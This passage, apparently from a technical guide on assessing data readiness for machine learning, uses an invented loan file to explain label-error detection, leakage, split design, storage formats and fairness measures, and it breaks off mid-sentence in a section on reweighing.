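Using a second labeller for every row is expensive. Confident learning finds the labels most worth checking, using only the existing labels and a model's predicted probabilities (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019, *Confident Learning*).

1. Train the model on part of the data and predict the rest, rotating the parts until every row has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Otherwise the model may simply have memorised the wrong labels.
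2. For each label, average the probability that the model gives to that label over all the rows that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. For each row, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the row out of the count.
4. Count the rows for each pair of given label and likely label.
5. Scale the counts so that they add up to the number of rows with each given label. The rows whose given and likely labels differ are the estimated errors.
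6. Rank the rows by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the best alternative, and review or remove as many as the estimate suggests.

The separate thresholds matter when one label is rare. Suppose the threshold is 0.92 for "repaid" and 0.35 for "defaulted", because the model seldom predicts default with much confidence. If a row labelled "repaid" has a 60% predicted chance of repayment and a 40% chance of default, an ordinary classifier would accept the label. Under confident learning, only "defaulted" reaches its threshold, so the row counts as a probable error. For the whole file, the counts might be:

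| Given label | Likely repaid | Likely defaulted | Rows with this label | Estimated errors after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 5,900 | 100 | 9,000 | 150 |
| Defaulted | 20 | 480 | 1,000 | 40 |

The estimate is 190 wrong labels, or 1.9%.

The lender has a strong reason not to act on this estimate alone. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, and it works best where a careful observer could work out the true label from the features. A loan application, unlike a picture of a leopard, does not settle the label, because it cannot show whether the borrower will repay. Many of the 190 borrowers may have repaid despite being high-risk, and deleting them would teach the model that risky borrowers always default. The lender should compare the flagged rows with its payment records and change only the labels that the records contradict.

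### Label errors in well-known test sets

The best-known audit of this kind is by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used the confident learning algorithm to flag possible label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, which counted as an error if fewer than three accepted the given label. On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors. The estimated label error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches).

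For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%. Experts then reviewed 1,934 of the images, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the workers' 5. They also judged 16% of the images they checked that the algorithm had not flagged to be mislabeled. This raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%.

Both figures depend on a broad definition of error. Among the unflagged images, 9.1% showed objects from two categories, one of which matched the given label. Only 3.2% had a single clearly better label, and in 3.7% neither of the labels on offer fitted. About half of the 20% therefore comes from allowing only one label per photograph. The 2019 paper had already reported similar problems with categories, estimating that 645 images of missiles were labelled "projectile", which is too general but hardly false.

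Northcutt and colleagues published corrected test sets. The corrections hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but they almost reversed the ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 if the share of test images with correctable label errors rose from about 3% to 9%.

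The paper's explanation is that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. That is plausible, but the selection of images may also have contributed. The corrected labels were suggestions from a ResNet-50 that the workers accepted, which probably favours models that make similar predictions. The calculation also assumes that additional errors would resemble the ones already found. The result is good evidence that systematic test errors can make the worse model score higher, but weak evidence that smaller models are generally safer for noisy data.

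### Experiments that damage data on purpose

Researchers test how much each fault matters by damaging fairly clean data by a known amount and measuring the loss in performance. Mohammed and colleagues did this in 4,905 runs, using ten datasets and 19 algorithms for classification (predicting a category), regression (predicting a number) and clustering. They damaged the training data, the test data or both. The table gives their ratings of the average loss when quality had fallen to about half. A low effect is under 5 percentage points, a moderate one 5 to 25, and a high one over 25.

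| Fault | Classification | Regression | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | High | High | High |
| Wrong feature values | High | High | High |
| Wrong labels | High | High | Low |
| Uneven classes | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Inconsistent spellings | Low | Low | Low |
| Exact duplicates | Low | Low | Low |

Few lenders have a file in which half the values are wrong, so the results at lower error levels are more useful. With less than 40% of the training values missing, classifiers lost little performance. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, most classifiers lost no more than 10 points of F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines false alarms and missed cases. Mohammed and colleagues conclude that models can train on such labels "without significant performance loss". But a 10-point loss is twice the limit they set for a low effect, and it could easily determine whether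 a loan model is worth using.

Missing values harmed classifiers most when they appeared only in the test data. Classifiers trained on complete rows and tested on very incomplete ones performed worse than a rule that always predicts the most common class. Classifiers whose training data also had missing values performed better. These experiments used a placeholder outside the column's normal range, such as −1, for each missing value, so part of the harm comes from the placeholder, which a linear model treats as a real and extreme number.

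The choice of model made a large difference. In regression, random forests, which average many decision trees, were the most robust in most cases, and linear models suffered most from missing values that appeared only in the test data. Small neural networks were sensitive to wrong labels. On the German Credit data, slight noise in the features lowered the simplest network's score by more than 10 points. Its score also dropped with only 5% duplicates, because each copy carries a lot of weight in a dataset of 1,000 loans. The clustering method OPTICS found only one cluster in a dataset of letter shapes once 10% of the values were missing.

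The low rating for duplicates reflects only their effect on learning. Mohammed and colleagues split the data before adding copies to each part separately, so no added copy could cross from training to test, and they did not measure the more serious effect of duplicates on evaluation. They also corrupted values at random and with one type of fault at a time, whereas real faults often occur together and affect some groups of people more than others.

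### How much imputation helps

Jäger and colleagues tested six ways of filling in missing values on 69 datasets. They removed 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the values under each of the three patterns of missingness, filled them in, and measured how much a simple model's predictions changed. According to Hiniduma and colleagues, predictions improved by up to 20% for classification and 15% for regression.

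Those gains occurred when the imputation method had learned from complete data and only the test set had gaps, a condition the survey leaves out. When the training data had gaps too, improvements rarely exceeded 1%. For classification with 30% or more of the values missing not at random, imputation usually made predictions worse. The conclusion puts the larger gains at 10% to 20% in more than three quarters of the experiments, but the detailed results for regression show gains of about 10% to 15% only towards the upper end, with 30% or 50% of the values missing.

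The loan file has gaps in its training data, so the lender should expect a gain closer to 1%, which does not justify an elaborate method. Random forests gave the best results overall and took an average of 226 seconds to train, compared with 6,275 for the discriminative deep learning method. For categorical columns with many values missing not at random, filling in the most common category often came closest to the true values.

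These experiments removed values artificially, and fewer studies examine real gaps. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* used records with their original gaps and found signs that some values were missing not at random. Models predicted well after good imputation, as long as an extra column marked the filled entries. Tree-based models that accept gaps directly did as well or better with a fraction of the computation. This makes sense if people's reasons for leaving a question blank are related to the outcome, because the model can then use the gap itself to make predictions. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* also includes naturally missing values and narrows the many methods down to a few that work well in most settings.

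### When cleaning does not help

Cleaning only the training data can make a model worse in use. If future applicants also leave the income question blank, a model trained only on complete rows won't have learned how to handle their applications. The lender should clean its past data only in ways that it can repeat for a new application. It can't repeat the deletion of incomplete rows, because it still has to assess applicants who leave questions blank. Deletion may also remove more of one group than another.

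Cleaning also does little when the errors weren't affecting the model. Li and colleagues, whose work Mohammed and colleagues summarise, cleaned real errors instead of adding artificial ones. Fixing missing values and wrong labels was more likely to improve classifiers, while removing duplicates and inconsistent spellings usually had little effect. Neutatz and colleagues found that software which builds models automatically could handle duplicates, inconsistencies and outliers, but not missing values. They also found that most benchmark datasets contain too few real errors for cleaning to matter, so a small average benefit on benchmarks doesn't show that cleaning a messier dataset would help as little.

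Test labels need more care than training labels because errors in them distort every later decision. If a model is right for 90% of loans and 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy will be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, and the lender might reject a good model. Systematic errors can make a bad model look good if it has learned the same mistake from the training labels.

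The lender should first replace the 400 false zeros in the loan file with explicit missing values and add a column that marks them. This takes almost no work, and the model will no longer treat those borrowers as having no income. Next, the lender should compare the test labels with its payment records. Standardizing the spelling of job titles can wait until tests with a trial model show that it makes a difference.

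## Checking structure, splits and storage (organisation)

Correct values can still give misleading results if a program reads them in the wrong unit, or if the same loans appear in both the training and test sets. The assessor therefore checks how the owner has described, divided and stored the data.

### The schema

A schema is a description of a dataset's tables that a program can read. Panta and colleagues expect it to cover the types, the units and the links between tables. Part of the schema for the invented loan file might look like this:

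| Column | Type | Unit | Allowed values | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `loan_id` | Text | – | Unique | – |
| `borrower_id` | Text | – | Any | Exactly one row in the borrower table |
| `income` | Number | Pounds a year | Blank, or 0 and above | – |
| `term` | Whole number | Months | 3 to 120 | – |
| `outcome` | Text | – | "repaid" or "defaulted" | – |

A program applies each rule to every value and reports the share that pass. If 50 of the 10,000 terms were text such as "5 years", 99.5% would have the declared type. The rule that every `loan_id` is unique would catch the file's 200 exact copies.

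To test the link, the program looks up each `borrower_id` in the borrower table and reports any that it finds twice or not at all. If a borrower appears twice there, joining the two tables duplicates each of that borrower's loans. The lender should compare the number of rows before and after every join.

Panta and colleagues reviewed three checking packages. Great Expectations, in which the data's owner writes rules like these, checked types and schemas well, but version 1.0 of AIDRIN checked neither. All three packages assume flat tables, so physicists would first have to flatten the many particle tracks in a collision record, and the packages can't check any links lost in the process.

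Some faults pass every rule that checks a single column. Suppose one branch records loan terms in years instead of months. Its five-year loans have a term of 5, which is a whole number in the allowed range, so the file loads without an error and the model treats them as five-month loans. The lender could catch this with a rule that the monthly payment times the term must be at least the amount lent. A £12,000 loan repaid at £220 a month would fail, because five payments total only £1,100.

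Wilkinson, Anantharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI*, give a real example from protein research. Some models learn from alignments, which line up related protein sequences and mark the gaps. In one common encoding, a gap is coded as 21, and using 20 instead "silently corrupts training". Both codes are whole numbers in the permitted range, so a type check can't detect the error. The best protection is to encode a few known sequences and compare the result with a trusted reference.

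### Choosing the split

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) explains that the right way to split the data depends on what will be new when someone uses the model.

- A split by *row* assigns each row at random. It suits independent cases that will go on resembling the old ones.
- A split by *person* keeps all of a person's rows on one side, and suits a model for new people.
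- A split by *site* holds out whole hospitals or branches. It suits a model that will move to a new place, but the estimate is very uncertain when there are few sites.
- A split by *time* trains on earlier cases and tests on later ones, as in forecasting.

Splitting data by the wrong unit can make a useless model look useful. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) compared splits by recording and by person in data on Parkinson's disease. In a dataset of 195 voice recordings of 32 people, splitting by person lowered the AUC from 0.892 to 0.780. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) In another dataset, of 5,875 recordings of 42 patients, the model predicted disease severity. Splitting by person lowered R², the share of the variation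 in severity that the model explains, from 0.105 to −0.037, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone.

The severity result is easier to interpret because only the grouping changed, whereas the main voice comparison also changed how the classes were weighted. Using a random forest, a more flexible model, did not close either gap. Recordings from the same person appeared on both sides of the split, so the models had probably learned to recognise people as well as the disease.

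The effect of time varies more across datasets. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that ignoring time inflated AUC by 0.023 on average in datasets that changed over time, and by almost nothing in the others. Only 14 datasets had verified timestamps, so the average is a rough guide.

The invented lender should split its loans by time, because it will use the model on future applicants. After removing the copies, it could train on the oldest 60% of its 9,800 loans, validate on the next 20% and test on the latest 20%. Some borrowers may have loans in both the training and test periods. This is not necessarily a fault, because future applicants will also include returning customers, but the lender should report results for new borrowers separately.

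A time split must also apply to the labels. A loan granted in 2023 that defaulted in 2025 had not yet defaulted at the end of 2024, so a model that simulates a decision on that date can't use the default as a label. For the same reason, the test set should contain only loans whose outcome is final.

Hiniduma and colleagues list 60/20/20, 70/15/15 and 80/10/10 as common ratios for training, validation and testing. They also cite work that recommends training on half the data, and a rule for linear regression that sets the ratio of training to held-out data at √*p* to 1, where *p* is the number of parameters. With 16 parameters, the ratio is 4 to 1.

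For the lender, the number of defaults in the test set matters more than the split ratio. If 10% of the test loans defaulted, a 20% test set would contain 196 defaults. If a model caught 60% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 7 percentage points. With a 10% test set, it would be almost 10 points.

### Leakage from copies and preparation steps

Suppose the lender had instead split its 10,000 rows at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, before removing the 200 copies. The probability that an original and its copy end up in different sets is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, so about 64 of the 2,000 test rows would have a duplicate in the training set. If the model is right for 92% of new loans but gets all 64 of these rows right because it has memorised their duplicates, its measured accuracy rises to about 92.3%.

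This error is small but grows with the number of copies and the model's capacity to memorise. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) tested five kinds of leakage on eight datasets with three types of model. The table gives the average change in AUC, in hundredths.

| Fault | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling with the whole file's average and spread | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with the whole file's median | −0.11 |
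| Copying 20% of the test rows into the training set | +1.52 |
| Choosing features with the help of the test labels | +1.93 |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome in the whole file | +2.42 |

The copies added 2.55 for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. Mohammed and colleagues left out this effect when they rated duplicates as nearly harmless.

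Leakage from scaling and filling gaps had a near-zero effect, although textbooks often use scaling as their main example of it. To scale incomes, a program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. If it calculates these from all the rows, the test set influences the training data, but only through two numbers that depend on thousands of other rows as well. Roth also found no average effect from scaling across 2,047 datasets. Both studies mostly used random splits of fairly stable data, so the result may not hold where the data drift over time.

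Leakage is much worse when a preparation step uses the labels. Suppose the lender replaces each occupation with its default rate in the whole file. If the only vet is in the test set, the new feature is that vet's outcome. In Sharma's experiments, this kind of leakage added 5.87 hundredths when each category had about two rows and 0.61 hundredths when it had 50. Filling gaps with medians was harmless, but an imputation method that predicts missing values from every other column, including the label, could leak in the same way.

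Choosing features before splitting the data can be just as damaging when there are many more features than people. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had 22,277 measurements of gene activity for each of 59 people. Picking the measurements that best separated patients from healthy people raised the AUC from 0.711 to 0.998 when it was done before the split. Picking measurements by how much they varied, without using the labels, did not inflate the AUC.

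The remedy is to split the data first, fit every preparation step on the training set alone, and then apply it unchanged to the test set. The lender should also use the test set only once. When Roth chose the best of ten model configurations by their test scores, AUC was 0.040 higher on average than with a random choice. Some of that gain came from choosing a better model, but much of it was luck that would not recur with new data.

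### Leakage in published research

These mistakes are common in science. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in their own fields. They have since revised their count.

| Version | Reviews | Fields | Affected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 20 | 17 | 329 |
| August 2023 | 22 | 17 | 294 |
| May 2024 | 41 | 30 | 648 |

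The 2023 figures come from the published version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), and the latest figures come from Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The total fell in 2023 although there were more reviews, apparently because the counting was stricter. The 2022 version counted all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, while the running list counts 16.

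The totals do not show how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors, and many of those don't say how many papers they examined. Among those that do, the share affected ranges from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they will have missed some cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Of 12 papers with complete code and data, four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, and only those four had leakage. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had misused a dataset whose missing values were already filled in, and one had used features that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three papers, and in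 the fourth their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

### How many examples are enough

An old rule of thumb for neural networks requires ten training examples per adjustable parameter, and Hiniduma and colleagues cite a stricter one that requires 50. A logistic regression with 20 features has 21 parameters, so it would need 210 or 1,050 loans, and the lender has more than enough. A small network with the same features and one layer of 50 units has 1,101 parameters and would need 11,010 or 55,050 loans, so the lender has too few to train it under either rule.

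Modern networks are routinely trained on less data than these rules require. ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25.6 million parameters, was trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, but the rule of ten would have required 256 million. The rules fail because the number of parameters is a poor measure of how freely a network fits its data. Training methods favour simpler patterns among the many that would fit, and developers often start from a network already trained on other data. The rules also don't account for rare labels or repeated measurements. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases if the model will be used on new people.

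A learning curve is a better test. The developer trains the same model on increasing amounts of data and measures each version on the same validation set. For the invented loan file, the results might be:

| Training loans | AUC |
|---|---|
| 735 | 0.68 |
| 1,470 | 0.72 |
| 2,940 | 0.74 |
| 5,880 | 0.75 |

Each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If that continues, the next doubling will add 0.005, and no amount of similar data will raise the AUC above 0.76. The lender would do better to look for more informative features than to buy more loan records. If the last doubling had added 0.04, buying more records would be the better choice.

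The developer should repeat each step with several random subsets, because small differences may be noise. In Roth's experiments, changing only the random seed typically moved a random forest's AUC by about 0.003. The curve applies only to that model and to more data of the same kind, so it can't be used to predict what loans from a new region would add.

### Storage for large-scale training

The loan file fits in a laptop's memory, so almost any format will do. Storage matters for readiness when training data run to terabytes and can't be read fast enough to keep expensive processors busy. If a processor can train on 400 examples a second but storage delivers only 100, the processor is idle 75% of the time. Tripling the read speed would triple the training speed.

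On a supercomputer, the number of files can matter more than their total size. Many of these machines use a shared file system in which a central server handles every request to open or close a file. If 250,000 proteins are stored in one file each, every pass through the data opens 250,000 files. Packing 1,000 proteins into each file, or shard, cuts this to 250. The developer should split the data into training and test sets before sharding, so that no shard contains both.

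The best storage format depends on the shape of the data. Zarr divides large regular grids into chunks that many processes can read at once, while NPZ, a compressed archive of arrays, does not support this. When Wilkinson and colleagues loaded climate data with 32 processes, Zarr was about three times as fast as NPZ, which did not get faster as processes were added. But proteins and molecules vary in size and don't fit a regular grid, and NPZ was among the better formats for them. None of the three packages that Panta and colleagues reviewed measures reading speed, so the assessor has to time it on the machine that will do the training.

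### A climate dataset at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has automated much of this work in an open-source program called REDI, which runs the stages that Brewer and colleagues described. One of its test cases is output from the climate simulation TaiESM1, prepared as the weather model ClimaX requires.

1. *Ingest.* REDI reads the simulation's NetCDF files, a standard climate format that stores names and units with the values.
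2. *Preprocess.* It converts the map from a grid of 192 × 288 points to one of 128 × 256, so that it matches other sources. Each new value is a weighted average of the nearest old ones. The new grid has 41% fewer points, which would be a poor trade for a model that needs fine detail.
3. *Transform.* It scales each variable to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise temperatures near 280 kelvin would swamp humidity values far below 1.
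4. *Structure.* It arranges the values in arrays by latitude, longitude and time.
5. *Shard.* It writes the arrays as NPZ files, divided by period into training, validation and test sets. A random split would put nearly identical neighbouring hours on both sides.

REDI can identify the scientific field, choose the steps and record the state of the data before and after each one. For unfamiliar data, it only proposes a plan, which a scientist can change. It can also inspect an existing workflow and warn of problems such as averages calculated from the test data. A separate function scores the data's readiness.

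Wilkinson and colleagues compared REDI's temperatures with a reference version on the same grid and found an average difference of about 0.01 kelvin. Writing the NPZ files took 428 of the run's 622 seconds, and changing the grid took about 17% of the total time. Reading or writing files also took most of the time for the fusion and materials data, but not for the protein data. In a preliminary test on another climate dataset, REDI kept at least 95% of the ideal speed-up on up to 100 of the supercomputer's nodes.

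These results are stronger evidence for REDI's accuracy and speed than for its main promise, which is to replace weeks of custom engineering with a single command. Wilkinson and colleagues measured computing time but not how much staff time REDI saves. The accuracy tests compare REDI with existing pipelines, so they would miss any mistake that REDI and those pipelines share.

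## Checking how groups and classes are represented (fairness)

After cleaning the loan file and deciding how to split it, the assessor compares the data for groups A and B. People use "biased data" to mean at least four different faults, which need separate checks:

- A group makes up a smaller share of the rows than of the people the model will serve.
- A group has the favourable label less often.
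- A group's labels or features contain more errors or gaps.
- One outcome is much rarer than the other.

A rare outcome may have nothing to do with groups of people. For simplicity, the figures below use the invented file's original 10,000 rows, including the copies.

### Measures for the loan file

Group B makes up 20% of the rows but 30% of the lender's market, so it has two thirds of the rows it would have if the file matched the market. AIDRIN instead measures the representation rate, which compares the groups' sizes with each other and needs no outside figure. The loan file's rate is 2,000/8,000, or 0.25. A file that matched the market would have a rate of 30/70, or 0.43. A perfect score of 1 would require equal group sizes, which would over-represent group B. An assessor therefore can't tell from the rate whether a file is representative without also knowing the market.

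The labels differ too, since borrowers repaid 92% of the loans to group A and 82% of those to group B. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, measure such gaps as a difference and as a ratio. The difference here is 0.10 and the ratio is 0.82/0.92, or 0.89. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US hiring, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the file passes. If the lender compares default rates instead, the difference is still 0.10, but the ratio is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, and the file fails.

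Hiniduma and colleagues introduced the target standard deviation for attributes with more than two values, such as ethnicity. It is the standard deviation of the groups' rates for one label. The two repayment rates are each 0.05 from their average of 0.87, so the result is 0.05. With more groups, the measure can understate a gap. If nine groups repaid 92% of their loans and a tenth repaid 82%, it would fall to 0.03, although the tenth group would still be 10 percentage points behind.

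The class imbalance ratio is the number of rows with the common label divided by the number with the rare one. For the loan file it is 9,000/1,000, or 9. According to Panta and colleagues, the program deepchecks fails a dataset by default when the rare label is less than a tenth as frequent as the common one. In the loan file it is one ninth as frequent, so the file narrowly passes.

| Measure | Result | Compared with | Verdict |
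|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of the rows | 20% | 30% of the market | Too low |
| Representation rate | 0.25 | 0.43 if the file matched the market | Too low |
| Difference in repayment rates | 0.10 | 0 | Unequal |
| Ratio of repayment rates | 0.89 | At least 0.8 | Pass |
| Ratio of default rates | 0.44 | At least 0.8 | Fail |
| Target standard deviation | 0.05 | 0 | Unequal |
| Class imbalance ratio | 9 | At most 10 | Pass |

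The four-fifths pass is the least informative of these results because the rule concerns decisions, such as whom a company hires, and repayment is the borrowers' own action. An assessor who reports only "pass" or "fail" also hides the choice of label that led to that result. Version 1.0 of AIDRIN had this weakness because its measure of group disparity gave only a yes-or-no flag for each group.

To find out whether errors are more common in one group, the assessor has to repeat the quality checks for each group. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 missing incomes belong to group B. Income is then missing from 20% of group B's rows and 7.5% of group A's, a difference that the overall figure of 10% doesn't show. Checking labels takes more work, because a random sample of 200 loans would contain only about 40 from group B. If two of those labels were wrong, group B's error rate could be anywhere from about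 1% to 17%. Checking 200 loans from each group would be better.

### Why rare outcomes appear under fairness

Panta and colleagues cite shared mathematics as a reason to assess rare outcomes under fairness, and the loan file suggests a practical reason too. A model that always predicts repayment is right for 90% of the loans but identifies no defaults. It is right for 92% of group A but only 82% of group B, so ignoring the rare outcome also leads to a higher error rate for group B.

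The same frameworks place class separability under fairness. Separability is how easily the classes can be told apart by their features, and it often matters more than the imbalance ratio. If every defaulter had a lower income than every borrower who repaid, a few dozen defaults would be enough to learn from. One measure of overlap between classes is the *R*-value, which Hiniduma and colleagues describe as the proportion of a class's rows that lie in regions shared with another class. An augmented version also accounts for the imbalance ratio.

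None of the three packages that Panta and colleagues reviewed measures separability, so the lender would have to calculate it itself, and should do so for each group. If defaulters and repayers overlap much more in group B than in other groups, the lender's features are less informative about group B, and the model will probably be less accurate for that group even if the file has plenty of its loans.

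### What the counts miss

A model can treat groups differently even without the column that records the group, because other columns may act as proxies for it. The lender can test for this by training a model to predict the group from the remaining columns. An AUC near 0.5 would mean this model found no usable proxies.

Data can contain proxies that nobody would notice. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, predicted patients' sex and self-reported race from microscope slides of tissue. They had 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients, and left out organs such as the prostate and ovary when predicting sex. The average AUC was 0.828 for sex and 0.662 for race. When they balanced the groups in training, the averages were still 0.822 and 0.644. They point out that a diagnostic model could use this information,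 but that its presence doesn't prove that any model does.

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) reports results for four kinds of model trained on 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State without using race. All four models' errors still differed between the two racial groups. This is not very surprising, since one of the features was the neighbourhood's minority population. With so many applications, a statistical test will also detect quite small differences. Removing that feature may not help much. The paper cites work by Hurlin and colleagues in which models trained without a suspect variable used correlated ones instead.

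**Intersecting groups.** Data can look fair on each attribute separately but be unfair to people with a particular combination of attributes. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, each has equal numbers of men and women, and a lender approves all the men in A, all the women in B, and no one else. The approval rate is 50% for each group and each sex, but the women in A and the men in B, who make up half of the applicants, are always rejected. The target standard deviation would not detect this because it is calculated for one attribute at a time, as Hiniduma and colleagues acknowledge.

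Dividing data by several attributes at once, such as race and sex, also quickly leaves few examples in each group. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) lists the counts for a training set of 66,760 chest X-rays. The set has 25,141 images of white men, 1,221 of Asian women and none of anyone under 18. The matching validation set has two images of Asian men, too few to measure how well a model works for them. If the lender divided group B by sex and five age bands, each of the ten combinations would have 36 defaults on average, and only about seven of those would be in a 20% test set.

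**Biased labels.** A label may record prejudice instead of what it is supposed to measure. For example, a hiring model trained on a company's past choices learns whom the company preferred. Staff can also influence repayment labels, which look more objective. Suppose they gave late payers in group A extra time but recorded late payers in group B as defaulters. If this accounted for 200 of group B's 360 defaults, the group's default rate under equal treatment would be 160/2,000, or 8%, the same as group A's. The unequal treatment would show up only in the payment histories, not in the file's counts.

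The file leaves out refused applicants, and the lender doesn't know whether they would have repaid. Atif and Giudici note that this gap is common in credit scoring. The gap also makes group B's 20% share ambiguous, because few of its members may have applied or the lender may have refused many of them.

The application records would settle that. Suppose 9,800 people from group A and 4,200 from group B applied, in line with the market, and the lender accepted 8,000 and 2,000 of them. The approval rates are 82% and 48%, a ratio of 0.58, so the lender's past decisions fail the four-fifths rule even though its repayment labels passed. The records still won't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid. To learn that, the lender would have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse.

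### Whether a data check predicts the model's behaviour

Shome and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets with four kinds of model, in 1,600 evaluations. They calculated the difference and the ratio on both the training labels and the model's predictions. When they trained on smaller samples, so that the mix of people and labels varied from run to run, the two sets of results mostly rose and fell together. With the full training sets, the mix hardly changed and the relationship mostly disappeared.

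So the lender can use the data measures to see that this year's file is more uneven than last year's, but they are much less useful for predicting how unequal the decisions will be. A cut-off can easily make a model more biased than its data, although Shome and colleagues consider such a model unlikely. Suppose a model has a perfect proxy for the group and no other useful feature, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 15%. It will approve everyone in group A, whose estimated risk is 8%, and nobody in group B, whose estimated risk is 18%. The ratio falls from 0.89 in the data to zero in the decisions.

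### Experiments with balanced data

Balancing the groups is the obvious remedy for under-representation, and it sometimes works. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) reports a fairly well-controlled comparison for detecting deepfake videos of people talking. Both training sets had 2,371 real videos and the same number of fakes, give or take one, and only the demographic mix differed. On the same balanced test set, models trained on the balanced mix were more accurate and fairer. On tabular data, *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that balancing the training batches cut the gap between groups in favourable predictions about tenfold on Adult, a standard income dataset.

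A better fairness score does not always mean better treatment, though. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compares models that classify faces as male or female. A model trained on a dataset called UTKFace had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.751 for Black faces, where 1 means parity with white faces. With a purpose-built balanced dataset the ratio rose to 0.952. The accuracy figures show how this came about:

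| Share classified correctly | UTKFace | Balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0% | 72.1% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 73.5% |
| White women | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| White men | 80.1% | 76.0% |

Accuracy rose a great deal for Black women, but it fell by slightly more for Black men and by about four points for white people of both sexes. The errors are more evenly spread, which may well be worthwhile, but there are not fewer of them. The datasets also came from different sources, so balance may not explain the whole change.

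Other experiments found little or no benefit. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took trained models for chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, and trained them further on 11 data mixes in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. Across that range, accuracy on the group rose by 0 to 14 percentage points, depending on the attribute that defined it. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the further training included them. When the researchers adapted two general radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by X-ray angle or imaging procedure improved average accuracy by two or three points.

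They explain that balance matters when the model represents the groups differently. Let ε be the largest distance between the model's internal representations of any two groups, comparing cases with the same label, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two models differ only in their final layer, the difference in their accuracy on any one group is at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. When ε is close to zero, the model learns almost as much about a group from another group's examples as from the group's own.

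This is a useful idea, and the measured distances did correlate with the effects of balancing. But the models had usually been trained on data from both groups before the experiment began, so the results may understate how much balance matters for a new model. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks, the effects on the models' loss were up to ten times as large.

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, found that balancing the training data closed the performance gap between men and women, but gaps between age groups persisted whatever the mix. Their basic model did worse on women when all or almost all of its training images came from men, though a training set that was 95% female produced no clear gap. The model did best on the youngest patients even when only 5% of the images came from patients aged 50 or under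 and 35% came from those over 80. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions on older skin harder to classify. They trained each model on only five versions of each mix and did no significance tests, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

These results are a reason for caution with studies that only observe a gap between groups. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model did worse on younger and older patients, who were under-represented in its training data. That could be due to their small numbers, but their X-rays may also be harder to read. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) varied a group's share in steps of 5% on data about law students, incomes and crime. It likewise proposes that when more representation doesn't reduce a gap, the cause is that the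 group is harder to learn.

To find out which applies to group B, the lender can draw a learning curve for that group alone. It trains the model on 500, then 1,000, then all of group B's training loans, keeping group A's training loans the same each time. More loans to group B are worth looking for only if the curve is still rising.

Until it has more loans from group B, the lender can match the market by giving each row from group B a weight of 1.5 and each row from group A a weight of 0.875. This adds no information about group B, but it gives that group's existing loans more influence on the model. Weighting the groups to 50% each would go too far, because the file's default rate would be 13%, compared with 11% for a file that matched the market.

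### Repairing labels and features

Equal group sizes leave each group's repayment rate as it was. Reweighing, which *The more the merrier* (2025) describes in a study of credit scoring, removes the link between group and label instead. Each row gets the weight

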